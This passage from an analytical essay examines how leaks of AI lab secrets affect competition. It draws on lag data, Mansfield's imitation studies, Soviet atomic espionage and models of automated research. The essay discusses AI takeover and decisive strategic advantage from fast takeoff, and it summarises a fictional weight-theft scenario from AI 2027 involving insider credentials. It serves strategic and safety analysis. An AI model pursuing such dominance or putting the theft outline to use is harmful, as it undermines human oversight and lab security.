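Other data don't show a clear trend. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, which suggests that open models were gaining. But Epoch AI's average lag across all benchmarks was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, though that increase is small enough that it could be little more than noise.

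If progress comes in cycles, a leak should be worth most at the start of a cycle, when only one lab knows that something new works. A theft of OpenAI's reasoning methods in early 2024 could have changed which company released the first reasoning model. By the spring of 2025, at least four competitors had working methods of their own, so the same files would have been worth much less to them.

### How other industries compare

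Companies in other industries have also found that their secrets leak. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something new, and generally knew in detail within about a year how a new product or process worked.

AI lags of four to seven months look short by comparison, and the true difference may be even larger, because Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, while the AI figures measure when they had a competing product. The closest AI equivalent to his figure would be the time rivals took to work out the method, which was less than seven months for RoseTTAFold and perhaps two weeks for Anthropic's version of reasoning. A year's delay would also matter more in AI than it did to most of his manufacturers, since methods improve 3x to 10x in a year at the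 rates discussed earlier.

Firms still needed time to turn that knowledge into a product. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield also reports on 48 new products that he and his colleagues studied in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. A firm that legally imitated one of them took about 70% as long as the innovator had and spent about 65% as much.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the original development time or more than 100% of it. For about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products that its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get. An AI lab that has read about a method may need similar tacit knowledge to make it work on thousands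 of chips.

Meta spent about 12% as much on compute for OPT-175B as OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, far below the 65% Mansfield found. Cheaper hardware accounts for much of the difference. Chemical companies in the 1970s could not expect their main input to become several times as efficient while they waited to copy a rival's product.

### Why a lag does not measure leakage

A follower can catch up quickly without any leak, and it can still be far behind even if it knows every secret, so a shrinking lag doesn't necessarily mean that secrets are leaking faster.

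Rivals catch up partly through independent discovery. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the research behind it, another developer would have made a similar discovery within about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. On the central estimate, someone who stole the idea the day OpenAI had it would have gained at most six months over a rival that kept working, and at the low end, one month.

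Labs also draw on many of the same ideas. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major lab was publishing research on having models use more compute when they answer. DeepSeek's release of R1 four months after o1-preview is therefore weak evidence that the company had learned OpenAI's secrets. DeepSeek may have needed only confirmation that a familiar idea worked at scale.

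Many small disclosures can together have a large effect. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models and software tools spread first and make it easier for others to build the large model. A follower that benefits from a cascade may appear to have stolen a training recipe when it has pieced one together from public material.

Leaks in opposite directions can cancel out. Researchers move both ways between companies, and Epoch AI points out that labs with plenty of compute can copy those with less, especially if the smaller labs publish their work. If the leader and the follower each learn a technique from the other that doubles training efficiency, the gap between them stays the same.

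Distillation shortens the lag without any leak of the training method, while less compute lengthens it. Training compute grows about 5x a year and methods improve 3x to 10x a year, so effective compute grows 15x to 50x a year. At that rate, a lab that knew all of the leader's methods but had a tenth of its compute would still be seven to ten months behind. Most of the lags measured for open models in 2026 are shorter than that, so if their developers really have only a tenth of the leader's compute, something else must be helping them.

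Unreleased models make the lag even harder to measure. If a leader keeps each model in-house for four months while a follower releases its own as soon as training ends, a public lag of four months means a real lag of eight. Closed labs sometimes never release their best models, and Epoch AI cites this as a reason its estimate may be too low. If a leader began releasing models sooner, the public lag would grow even if rivals were learning its methods as quickly as before.

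To work out how much a leak contributed, an investigator would have to estimate when the follower would have caught up without it. The lag alone is not enough, because two companies might each match a leader after five months, one with a stolen training method and few chips, the other with its own method and plenty of chips.

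## Which rivals can make use of a leaked insight?

A rival needs compute, data and skilled people to use a leaked training method, so the same leak could let one lab catch up with the leader while another remains far behind.

A lab needs compute both to test a method and to train with it. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI labs buy goes to experiments. Suppose that testing whether a leaked method works on a lab's own models takes 0.2 units of compute. That is 2% of the total for a lab with 10 units and 20% for a lab with one. Testing five leaked methods would use all of the smaller lab's compute and leave none for training.

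The data a lab needs depends on the method. A trick for filtering web text works on text that anyone can collect, but a new form of reinforcement learning may need thousands of practice tasks with answers a computer can check. A lab without such tasks has to write or buy them.

Hiring engineers is harder than buying chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that having a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model, since spreading a training run over more chips creates bottlenecks that take skill to avoid. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which a stolen document may not contain.

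### How much of the gap a leak closes

Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and methods with an efficiency of 3, while a follower has one unit and an efficiency of 1. The leader's effective compute is 30 and the follower's is 1, so the capability gap is 30 to 1. If all of the leader's methods leak, the follower's effective compute rises to 3 and the gap falls to 10 to 1. The remaining gap comes from compute, so stealing methods would not reduce it.

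A rival with 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1 starts with a gap of only 3, and the same leak closes it. The table adds two other recipients, both also with an efficiency of 1 before the leak.

| Recipient | Compute | Leader's advantage before the leak | Leader's advantage after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with twice the leader's compute | 20 | 1.5x | None: the recipient is 2x ahead |
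| Lab with the same compute | 10 | 3x | None: the two are level |
| Lab with a tenth of the compute | 1 | 30x | 10x |
| Small team | 0.01 | 3,000x | 1,000x |

The leak triples every recipient's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15x to 50x a year, as the earlier estimates imply, tripling it equals three to five months of growth. That is enough for the lab with the same compute as the leader to catch up. The lab with a tenth of the compute was 10 to 15 months behind and is still seven to 10 months behind after the leak.

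Few recipients would get the full benefit. If their engineers got only a 2x gain from the leaked methods, a rival with equal compute would still be 1.5x behind, and the compute-poor rival would be 15x behind. The compute-poor rival is more likely to fall short, because some methods bring larger gains at larger scales.

### When a method reaches everyone

Pilz and colleagues modeled what happens when training becomes more efficient for all developers at once. In their model, money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, so cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise the performance a dollar buys.

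The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the companies that spend the most reach new capabilities first. Companies with moderate budgets reach them next, followed by individuals and small research groups, and by then the largest investors usually have better models.

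The lead of labs with more compute shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the compute could hardly do the job better. A follower could catch up completely on a task like this without matching the leader's compute.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. They later relax this assumption because leading developers keep many of their advances to themselves. A leak makes the assumption more accurate, but unlike a new discovery that everyone shares, it helps only the recipients, because the leader already has the method.

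In the example above, suppose that some dangerous capability requires three units of effective compute. The lab with one unit of compute reaches that level as soon as it implements the leaked methods. Without the leak, it would have needed another year if methods improved 3x a year. The small team has only 0.03 units even after the leak. If its budget and chip prices stayed the same, it would need another two years of progress at 10x a year, or about four at 3x.

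### Copying in both directions

A compute-poor lab gains less from leaks if the leader copies its insights in return, which Epoch AI says often happens. DeepSeek, for example, published papers on its own methods for saving memory and simplifying reinforcement learning, which any richer competitor could read.

Suppose the follower with one unit of compute has also found its own method that doubles efficiency, and that the two labs' methods work together. The follower's effective compute is 2 and the leader's is 30, or 15 times as much. If the leader's methods leak to the follower, this ratio falls to 5. If the follower's method also reaches the leader, the ratio rises to 10, the same as the ratio of their actual compute.

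The richer labs can also hire the people who make discoveries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers move the other way, such as from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but a lab that pays half as much will probably struggle to keep its best people.

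Economists have found that companies benefit from other companies' research, though the effect seems too small to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that when firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This is weak evidence about AI labs, because market value is a poor proxy for model quality.

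The main counterargument is that some breakthroughs are large enough to matter even across a tenfold gap. Epoch AI accepts that reasoning models may be an exception, and Ho and Berg's central estimate for them was a gain of about 10x. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and argue that countries or companies with the best algorithms could offset a hardware disadvantage, citing DeepSeek's success with much less compute. But DeepSeek developed many of its methods itself, so its success is better evidence for the value of good algorithms than for the value of stealing them.

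A lab that copies a breakthrough worth a tenfold increase in compute still can't catch the lab it copied if that lab has ten times as much compute and uses the same breakthrough. But it can draw level with a third company that has plenty of compute and hasn't yet adopted the method. DeepSeek announced R1 about a month before xAI and Anthropic announced their own reasoning models. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method, but a thief with the same number of chips could have had a similar opportunity, which would have lasted only until the richer companies released their reasoning models.

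### What the Soviet Union got from its atomic spies

The Soviet atomic bomb project shows how much work can remain after a theft. In October 1941, a Soviet agent in London obtained a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets data on plutonium and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

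The historian David Holloway describes what the Soviet Union did with this material in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The British report went unused for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap. Fuchs's plutonium data gave Soviet physicists measurements they could not have made themselves, because they had no plutonium. They also based their first bomb, tested in August 1949, on the American design.

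Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. This protected the source but used up some of the time the theft had saved.

The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project "a year or two" in total. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited "some estimates" of about two years. Holloway says only that the project would have gone more slowly without the intelligence. In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved well, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and redid all of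 the work.

Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union had a bomb four years later. If spying saved one to two years, the program would otherwise have taken five or six, so the theft shortened it by a fifth to a third, which is a large saving but still left most of the work to be done.

Most of that work went into producing material for the bomb. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. Engineers had to shut down a reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The lowest estimate of the time that spying saved the whole project is also a year.

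Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in a CIA journal, notes that the Soviet Union took slightly longer to build its nuclear industry than the Americans took for the whole Manhattan Project. By comparison, the imitators Mansfield studied took about 70% as long as the original innovator. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, which explains some of the delay. But Dennis also argues that Soviet engineers had to reinvent skills that the Americans had learned through practice and that were missing from Fuchs's documents.

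Even the Americans had underestimated how much they would need these skills. The Independent recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

Stolen ideas can also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet leadership set up two groups to work on such a weapon and showed the stolen concept to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. According to Physics Today, the American physicist Hans Bethe had argued a year earlier that the early American program had been wrong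 on every important point and that anyone who followed it would fail in the same way, but Teller disagreed.

An AI lab that steals research notes from the middle of a competitor's project might spend months on an approach that the competitor was about to abandon.

### Where the comparison fails for software

The Soviet case probably overstates how long a well-equipped AI lab would take to use a stolen training method. Wellerstein says that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material, and the Soviet Union had to work out most of that itself. A frontier lab already has its chips and data centers, so it is more like a country that had a stockpile of plutonium when Fuchs's plans arrived. The Soviet comparison works better for a lab that can't get enough chips, since it also lacks what takes longest to build.

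Code also transfers more skill than a blueprint does. A machinist who received drawings of a plutonium core still had to learn how to shape the metal. A computer running a stolen training program follows the original engineers' instructions, including settings they chose through experience and never explained. The recipient must adapt the program to its own systems, but it doesn't have to rediscover every setting.

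Skills can also be built into standard tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. AI labs do something similar when they write software that detects a failing training run and restarts it. If that software leaks, a less experienced team could benefit from skills it doesn't have.

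An AI lab can test much of what it steals on small models within days, whereas Soviet physicists couldn't test a plutonium bomb until they had made enough plutonium. Small tests may miss an insight that works only at scale, but they can rule out many mistakes early.

AI labs can also hire the people who did the work, whereas the Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but not Fuchs himself. But hiring them may not be enough. Dennis notes that Britain had access to Fuchs and still had problems when it tried to copy the American bomb.

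Delay matters more in AI because training methods lose their value faster than bomb designs did. The American design from 1945 was still worth having in 1949. At 3x a year, algorithmic progress over four years amounts to a factor of 81, so a training method that took that long to put into practice would probably be worth very little. A slow recipient might therefore get less from a stolen AI method than the Soviet Union got from the bomb design, even though the method is easier to copy.

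### Which pairs of developers are most affected

A leak can change which lab is ahead when the recipient has at least as much compute as the lab that lost the secret. This makes a small lab with unusually good methods vulnerable to a bigger competitor. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A company with inefficient models would have more to gain from a rival's methods than one whose methods were already excellent.

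Leaks also matter a great deal between well-funded labs of similar size. These labs already have the chips and experienced staff to use a new method quickly, and a modest gain in efficiency might decide which has the better model. Pilz and colleagues note that a small lead can bring large rewards in fields where customers care mainly about beating an opponent, such as financial trading. Any one leak helps less if the labs already use many of the same methods.

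A leaked insight can help labs with much less compute narrow the gap, but they would probably remain behind. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu did together, according to Epoch AI. A leak would be more useful to such companies if they could get more chips. Doubling a lab's compute and tripling its efficiency would raise its effective compute sixfold. Export controls on chips therefore also limit what a Chinese lab can do with a stolen method. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese labs will narrow much in the next two or three years, and many of today's secrets will probably be out of date by then.

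Small actors can do very little with a recipe for pretraining a frontier model except sell it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that post-training and inference techniques, which improve a finished model, are often cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model that anyone can download. The model's developer has already paid for the most expensive part of the work. Such a leak might give a small group a capability it could not have afforded to develop, even if the leak has no effect on competition between frontier labs.

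## Would leaks matter more once AI does the research?

A lag of a few months is a small disadvantage while people do most of the research. If methods improve 3x a year, a lab four months behind is behind by a factor of about 1.4. If AI systems took over the research and made it ten times as fast, the same lag would put the lab behind by a factor of 39.

A gap that large could give the leading lab, or a government that controlled the lab, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. One project is more likely to get that far ahead if it can keep its insights to itself. If those insights keep reaching other labs, several projects may go through the takeoff at about the same time.

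### Would growth stay in one place?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected their blog posts in a 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean that an AI improves itself, uses its greater ability to improve itself again, and soon far surpasses everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours.

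Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that the increase would be local. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and neither could simply plug in the other's. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs. An AI could rewrite its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently. He concluded that an AI's improvements to itself, and the further improvements they made possible, were "likely to stay local".

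Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standard ones. Developers who share those standards can build on one another's work, he wrote, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, he listed information leaks among the things that could reduce inequality between competing projects, even if nobody intended to cooperate. He guessed that output might still double every week to month, but with the gains spread across a whole economy.

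Hanson seems to have been right about standards. The frontier labs all build on the transformer, so a training insight from one usually makes sense at another. Yudkowsky's argument works better for what a model has learned. A lab can't move a skill from a competitor's model into its own, so it has to steal the whole model or train on that model's answers. Yudkowsky also accepted that general algorithms would be easier to trade than learned content. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Yudkowsky greatly underrated compute, which a leak can't supply.

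Yudkowsky thought that people would be in trouble even if AIs shared their improvements, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Leaks might therefore keep several AI projects level with one another without helping anyone else keep up.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the speed of takeoff to the number of projects that could compete in it. If a takeoff lasts only a few weeks, a project six months behind won't have started its own by the time the leader finishes. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at once.

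*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) questioned whether a gradual takeoff would prevent one project from dominating. Kokotajlo describes the opposing view as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, where trade and "technology stealing" spread growth among many projects and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. He replied that AI might make technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast. A lead of 3 years at the slower speed, or 0.3 years at the faster one, could then be enough, since either would equal 30 years of progress at the old speed. A project could maintain such a lead partly by hoarding its innovations. But according to a summary of Kokotajlo's post, the argument fails if leaks also become at least ten times as fast.

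Kokotajlo later recommended against including the post in a review of the best writing from 2019. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of its key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The post is therefore weak evidence that a gradual takeoff would produce a dominant project, but it identifies the speed of leaks as a factor in the outcome.

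### How AI research could feed on itself

These arguments all assume that AI can make research much faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask how far this could go without more chips. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote worker at a frontier lab. A software intelligence explosion would occur if these systems improved AI software faster and faster on the same hardware.

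Eth and Davidson start from the premise that training a model takes much more compute than running it. In 2025, a lab with enough chips to train a frontier model could probably use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might not be as productive as people at first. If each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But running them would soon take less compute.

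Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in 2025. They speculate that automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The pace after that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If one AI writes one research paper a month and it takes two papers to double efficiency, the same chips can run two AIs after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though more AIs are doing the research.

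If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in 1.5 months. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

Eth and Davidson express the difference as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The image recognition estimate, which had a range of 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI.

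After allowing for improvements these estimates miss, Eth and Davidson arrive at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers got more compute each year and these AIs would not. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't intervene, though they are reluctant to give a number.

The value of r also affects how a lag changes when nothing leaks. Suppose two identical labs automate their research 30 days apart, and each lab's first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the leader goes from 2x ahead after its first doubling to about 1.2x ahead after its fifth. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the leader is roughly 10x ahead after its fifth. A follower can therefore draw closer without any leaks if progress slows, but a head start of only a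 month could become very large if progress accelerates.

### A simple model of leaks

The following model is an invented illustration of how leaks and faster research might interact. It has two labs with equal compute, so the only difference between them is how efficient their methods are. G is the natural logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's. It is 0 when the labs are level and about 0.69 when the leader is twice as efficient. The rate at which G changes each month is:

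g − f − λG

Here g is the leader's rate of improvement, f is the rate the follower achieves by itself, and λ (lambda) is the share of the gap G that leaks close each month. The leader's research widens the gap, while leaks and the follower's research narrow it. A bigger gap gives the follower more to learn, so leaks narrow it faster, and G eventually settles at (g − f)/λ.

If the leader's methods improve 3x a year, g is about 0.0916 a month. If f is half of that, the follower would improve about 1.7x a year on its own. With λ at 0.2, G settles at about 0.23, so the leader is 1.26 times as efficient as the follower. The lag in the table is G divided by g, which is how long ago the leader's methods were as good as the follower's are now.

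| Case | Leader's advantage | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.26x | 2.5 months |
| Leader ten times as fast | 77x | 4.8 months |
| Leader ten times as fast, leaks twice as fast | 9x | 2.4 months |
| Both labs ten times as fast | 10x | 2.5 months |
| Both labs and leaks ten times as fast | 1.26x | About a week |

When both labs speed up tenfold, the follower is still 2.5 months behind, but that lag now amounts to a 10x gap instead of a 1.26x gap. The lag in months therefore doesn't show how much the gap has grown.

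Leaks also have a much bigger effect when research is fast. In the starting case, doubling λ would reduce the leader's advantage only from 1.26x to 1.12x. Once the leader is ten times as fast, doubling λ would reduce the advantage from 77x to 9x.

The last row shows the exception to Kokotajlo's argument. If leaks speed up as much as research does, the leader's advantage stays at 1.26x. It is hard to say whether they would. AI could help a thief understand and adapt stolen code within hours, but researchers would still take weeks to change jobs, and they might understand less of what their employer's AI systems had discovered.

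The gap takes time to reach these levels. Six months after speeding up tenfold, the leader would have methods 243 times as efficient as when it started, and the follower would trail by about 22x, compared with about 230x if nothing leaked.

The results are very sensitive to λ, which has no good measurement. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open models at four months. If the whole lag came from methods, λ would be 0.125 in the starting case, and a leader ten times as fast would end up more than 1,000x ahead instead of 77x. The exact figures therefore matter less than how quickly they change.

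The model is simplified in several important ways. Its rates are constant, the follower can use leaks immediately, and nothing leaks from the follower to the leader. Methods can also become more efficient without limit. At ten times the normal speed, the leader's efficiency would improve 59,000-fold in a year, which may be more than is possible. And f stays fixed as the follower learns, although a follower with better AI could do its own research faster.

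### The theft of Agent-2

That last effect is central to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the scenario for which Dean wrote his security forecast. It follows two fictional labs, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival DeepCent, and includes enough figures to show how Kokotajlo and his colleagues think theft and automated research would interact.

In the story, Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain for years. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Anyone who stole Agent-1's weights could speed up their own research by almost as much. By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so they have to choose between stealing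 Agent-1 and waiting for a better model.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which tripled the speed of OpenBrain's progress in January. The attackers use an insider's credentials to reach about 25 servers and take around 4% of the weights from each, finishing in under two hours. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. Its spies regularly get algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them.

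By August, OpenBrain's AI systems make its research 25 times as fast. DeepCent has trained the stolen Agent-2 further, which makes its own research 10 times as fast. It is two months behind OpenBrain and has half as much compute. Its last spy passes on the design of the next model, Agent-3, and plans for Agent-4 before American officials catch the spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

DeepCent's lag has fallen from six months to two, but its methods may be further behind than before. If methods ordinarily improve 3x a year, a six-month lag at OpenBrain's early 2026 speed is a 2.3x gap. A two-month lag is a gap of about 6x at the tenfold speed OpenBrain reached in June 2027, and about 97x at its faster August speed. These estimates attribute the entire lag to methods, though some of it comes from DeepCent's shortage of chips.

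DeepCent can use copies of the stolen Agent-2 for its own research, but the theft doesn't give it any more chips. In the scenario, this is the main reason it can't catch up.

The story provides very little evidence about what will happen. Its authors thought the pace in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, and their median date for a superhuman coder was later than the story's date. In July 2025, they pushed that median back by another 1.5 years. A slower pace would give DeepCent more time to use what it stole, but also give OpenBrain more time to catch spies.

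### Would secrets go out of date too quickly?

Faster research makes secrets go out of date sooner, which might make stealing them pointless. If methods improve 3x a year, a training recipe that takes three months to reach a rival is 1.3x behind the leader's current methods when it arrives. If the same improvement took a tenth of the time, the recipe would be 16x behind.

But an old recipe could still greatly help a lab whose own methods were even older. If a follower is six months behind and obtains a three-month-old recipe, it halves its lag. At the ordinary speed, this reduces the leader's advantage from 1.7x to 1.3x. At ten times that speed, the advantage falls from 243x to 16x. At the faster speed, the stolen recipe helps much more at first, but the benefit disappears much sooner.

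A spy who reports every week would therefore become more valuable compared with a researcher who changes jobs once. Human researchers may also know less than before. By June 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully, and even the best often suggest ideas that the AI systems rejected weeks earlier. An attacker might learn more from a compromised AI research agent, which could have access to thousands of experiments.

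AI systems might also produce improvements that are harder to share. Human teams tend to look for general methods they can explain and reuse, but a million AI researchers could make thousands of small changes, each suited to one lab's model and code. A rival with a different model might gain little from copying them. If so, useful insights would leak more slowly as research sped up, and Yudkowsky's prediction of local growth would become more plausible.

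### Experiments and training still take time

AI systems doing research could come up with ideas very quickly, but they would still need chips to test them. Epoch AI's post cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations that look good at small scale fail at large scale. If large tests are unavoidable, compute limits how fast a lab can learn, however many AI researchers it runs.

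In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders would at 30 times their normal speed. But OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast.

Eth and Davidson think AI systems doing research could partly get around the limit on compute by finding bugs before running an experiment, stopping it as soon as the result was clear, and learning more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient software would also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

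Training runs are another possible delay, but they could get shorter too. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total can't exceed 20 months, no matter how many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. The lab would have to use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of training a better model. Davidson estimates that retraining might make the path from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

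These delays would limit how far the leader could pull ahead, but leaks would still matter. A lab with a million AI researchers would have more ideas than it could test, so a rival's experimental results would be especially useful.

A follower that steals a recipe also has to wait while it trains a model. During a three-month training run, a leader progressing at ten times the normal speed would improve its methods 16-fold. A follower could use stolen weights without this wait, so weights would become more valuable compared with insights.

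### Using the leader's own models

A follower may not need to steal anything if the leader sells access to its best models. Suppose a lab develops three generations of a model, using each to help develop the next, and then releases the third. A rival can use that model to develop a fourth without having developed the first two. In the simple model of leaks, this would raise f. If AI sped up the rival's research as much as the leader's, the rival would trail by 10x instead of 77x.

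The leader could prevent this by keeping its best research models in-house. It could also sell a weaker version or limit how much each customer uses. Automated research takes many requests, so a limit might hinder a competing lab without affecting most other customers. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-3 in the part of the story before Agent-4. It sells Agent-3-mini instead, which is less capable and costs a tenth as much.

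Even a lab that releases its best model usually finishes it months before release. If the lab uses a model for four months before releasing it, and research is moving at ten times its normal speed, the lab's methods will have improved 39-fold by the time the model is released. Rivals would still benefit from the released model, but they couldn't catch up with the leader by relying on it.

But keeping models in-house would cost the leader revenue. Hanson warned in his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists tend to imagine largely self-sufficient groups and forget how much everyone depends on trade. A lab that refused to sell its best work might have to buy fewer chips, unless investors or a government paid for them. Its rivals might also refuse to share their own innovations.

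### How far has automation got?

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson could point mainly to AI tools that helped with parts of AI research. Several researchers had told them that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot roughly doubled their productivity while programming. OpenAI's o1-preview had made progress on two of seven AI research tasks from the testing organization METR. These examples are now well out of date, and current models can do much longer and harder tasks.

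The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research has become. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes 1.7 times as fast. The other 60% is spent on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results.

People can move to the tasks that AI can't do. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI took over 95% of tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. That would help a lot if the remaining tasks were choosing which ideas to test, but much less if the lab were mostly waiting for a training run to finish.

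Ho doubts that automated research would lead to an explosion. In the post for Epoch AI, he points out that existing estimates of r are based on software improving 3x a year. His own best guess of 10x would make the estimates several times higher. But he thinks they also attribute to research some gains that came from training on more compute. If most of the benefit of the transformer appeared only because labs kept building larger models, adding a million AI researchers without adding chips might achieve much less than the estimates suggest.

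He considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into this, but he would still put the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at around 15% if AI research were automated. That chance is low, but it matters because such an improvement would change so much. His doubts depend heavily on the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and may not apply to progress from better data.

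Ho does expect automation to speed up AI progress, and a much smaller speedup would make leaks matter more. In the simple model of leaks, if the leader became three times as fast while the follower's own rate and the leak rate λ stayed the same, the leader would end up 3.1x ahead instead of 1.26x. Doubling the leak rate would then cut that lead to 1.8x.

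## Do leaks make the race between labs more dangerous?

A leak can change what a rival lab can do, what it believes, or both. Know-how, such as a stolen training recipe, makes the rival more capable. News of progress, such as a rumor that a competitor has finished a much better model, contains nothing about how to train one, but it may lead the rival to hurry or give up. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

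Both kinds of leak can affect safety because testing a model carefully takes time, staff and compute that a lab could otherwise use to get ahead.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI works as intended with probability 0.6 and causes a disaster with probability 0.4.

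A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

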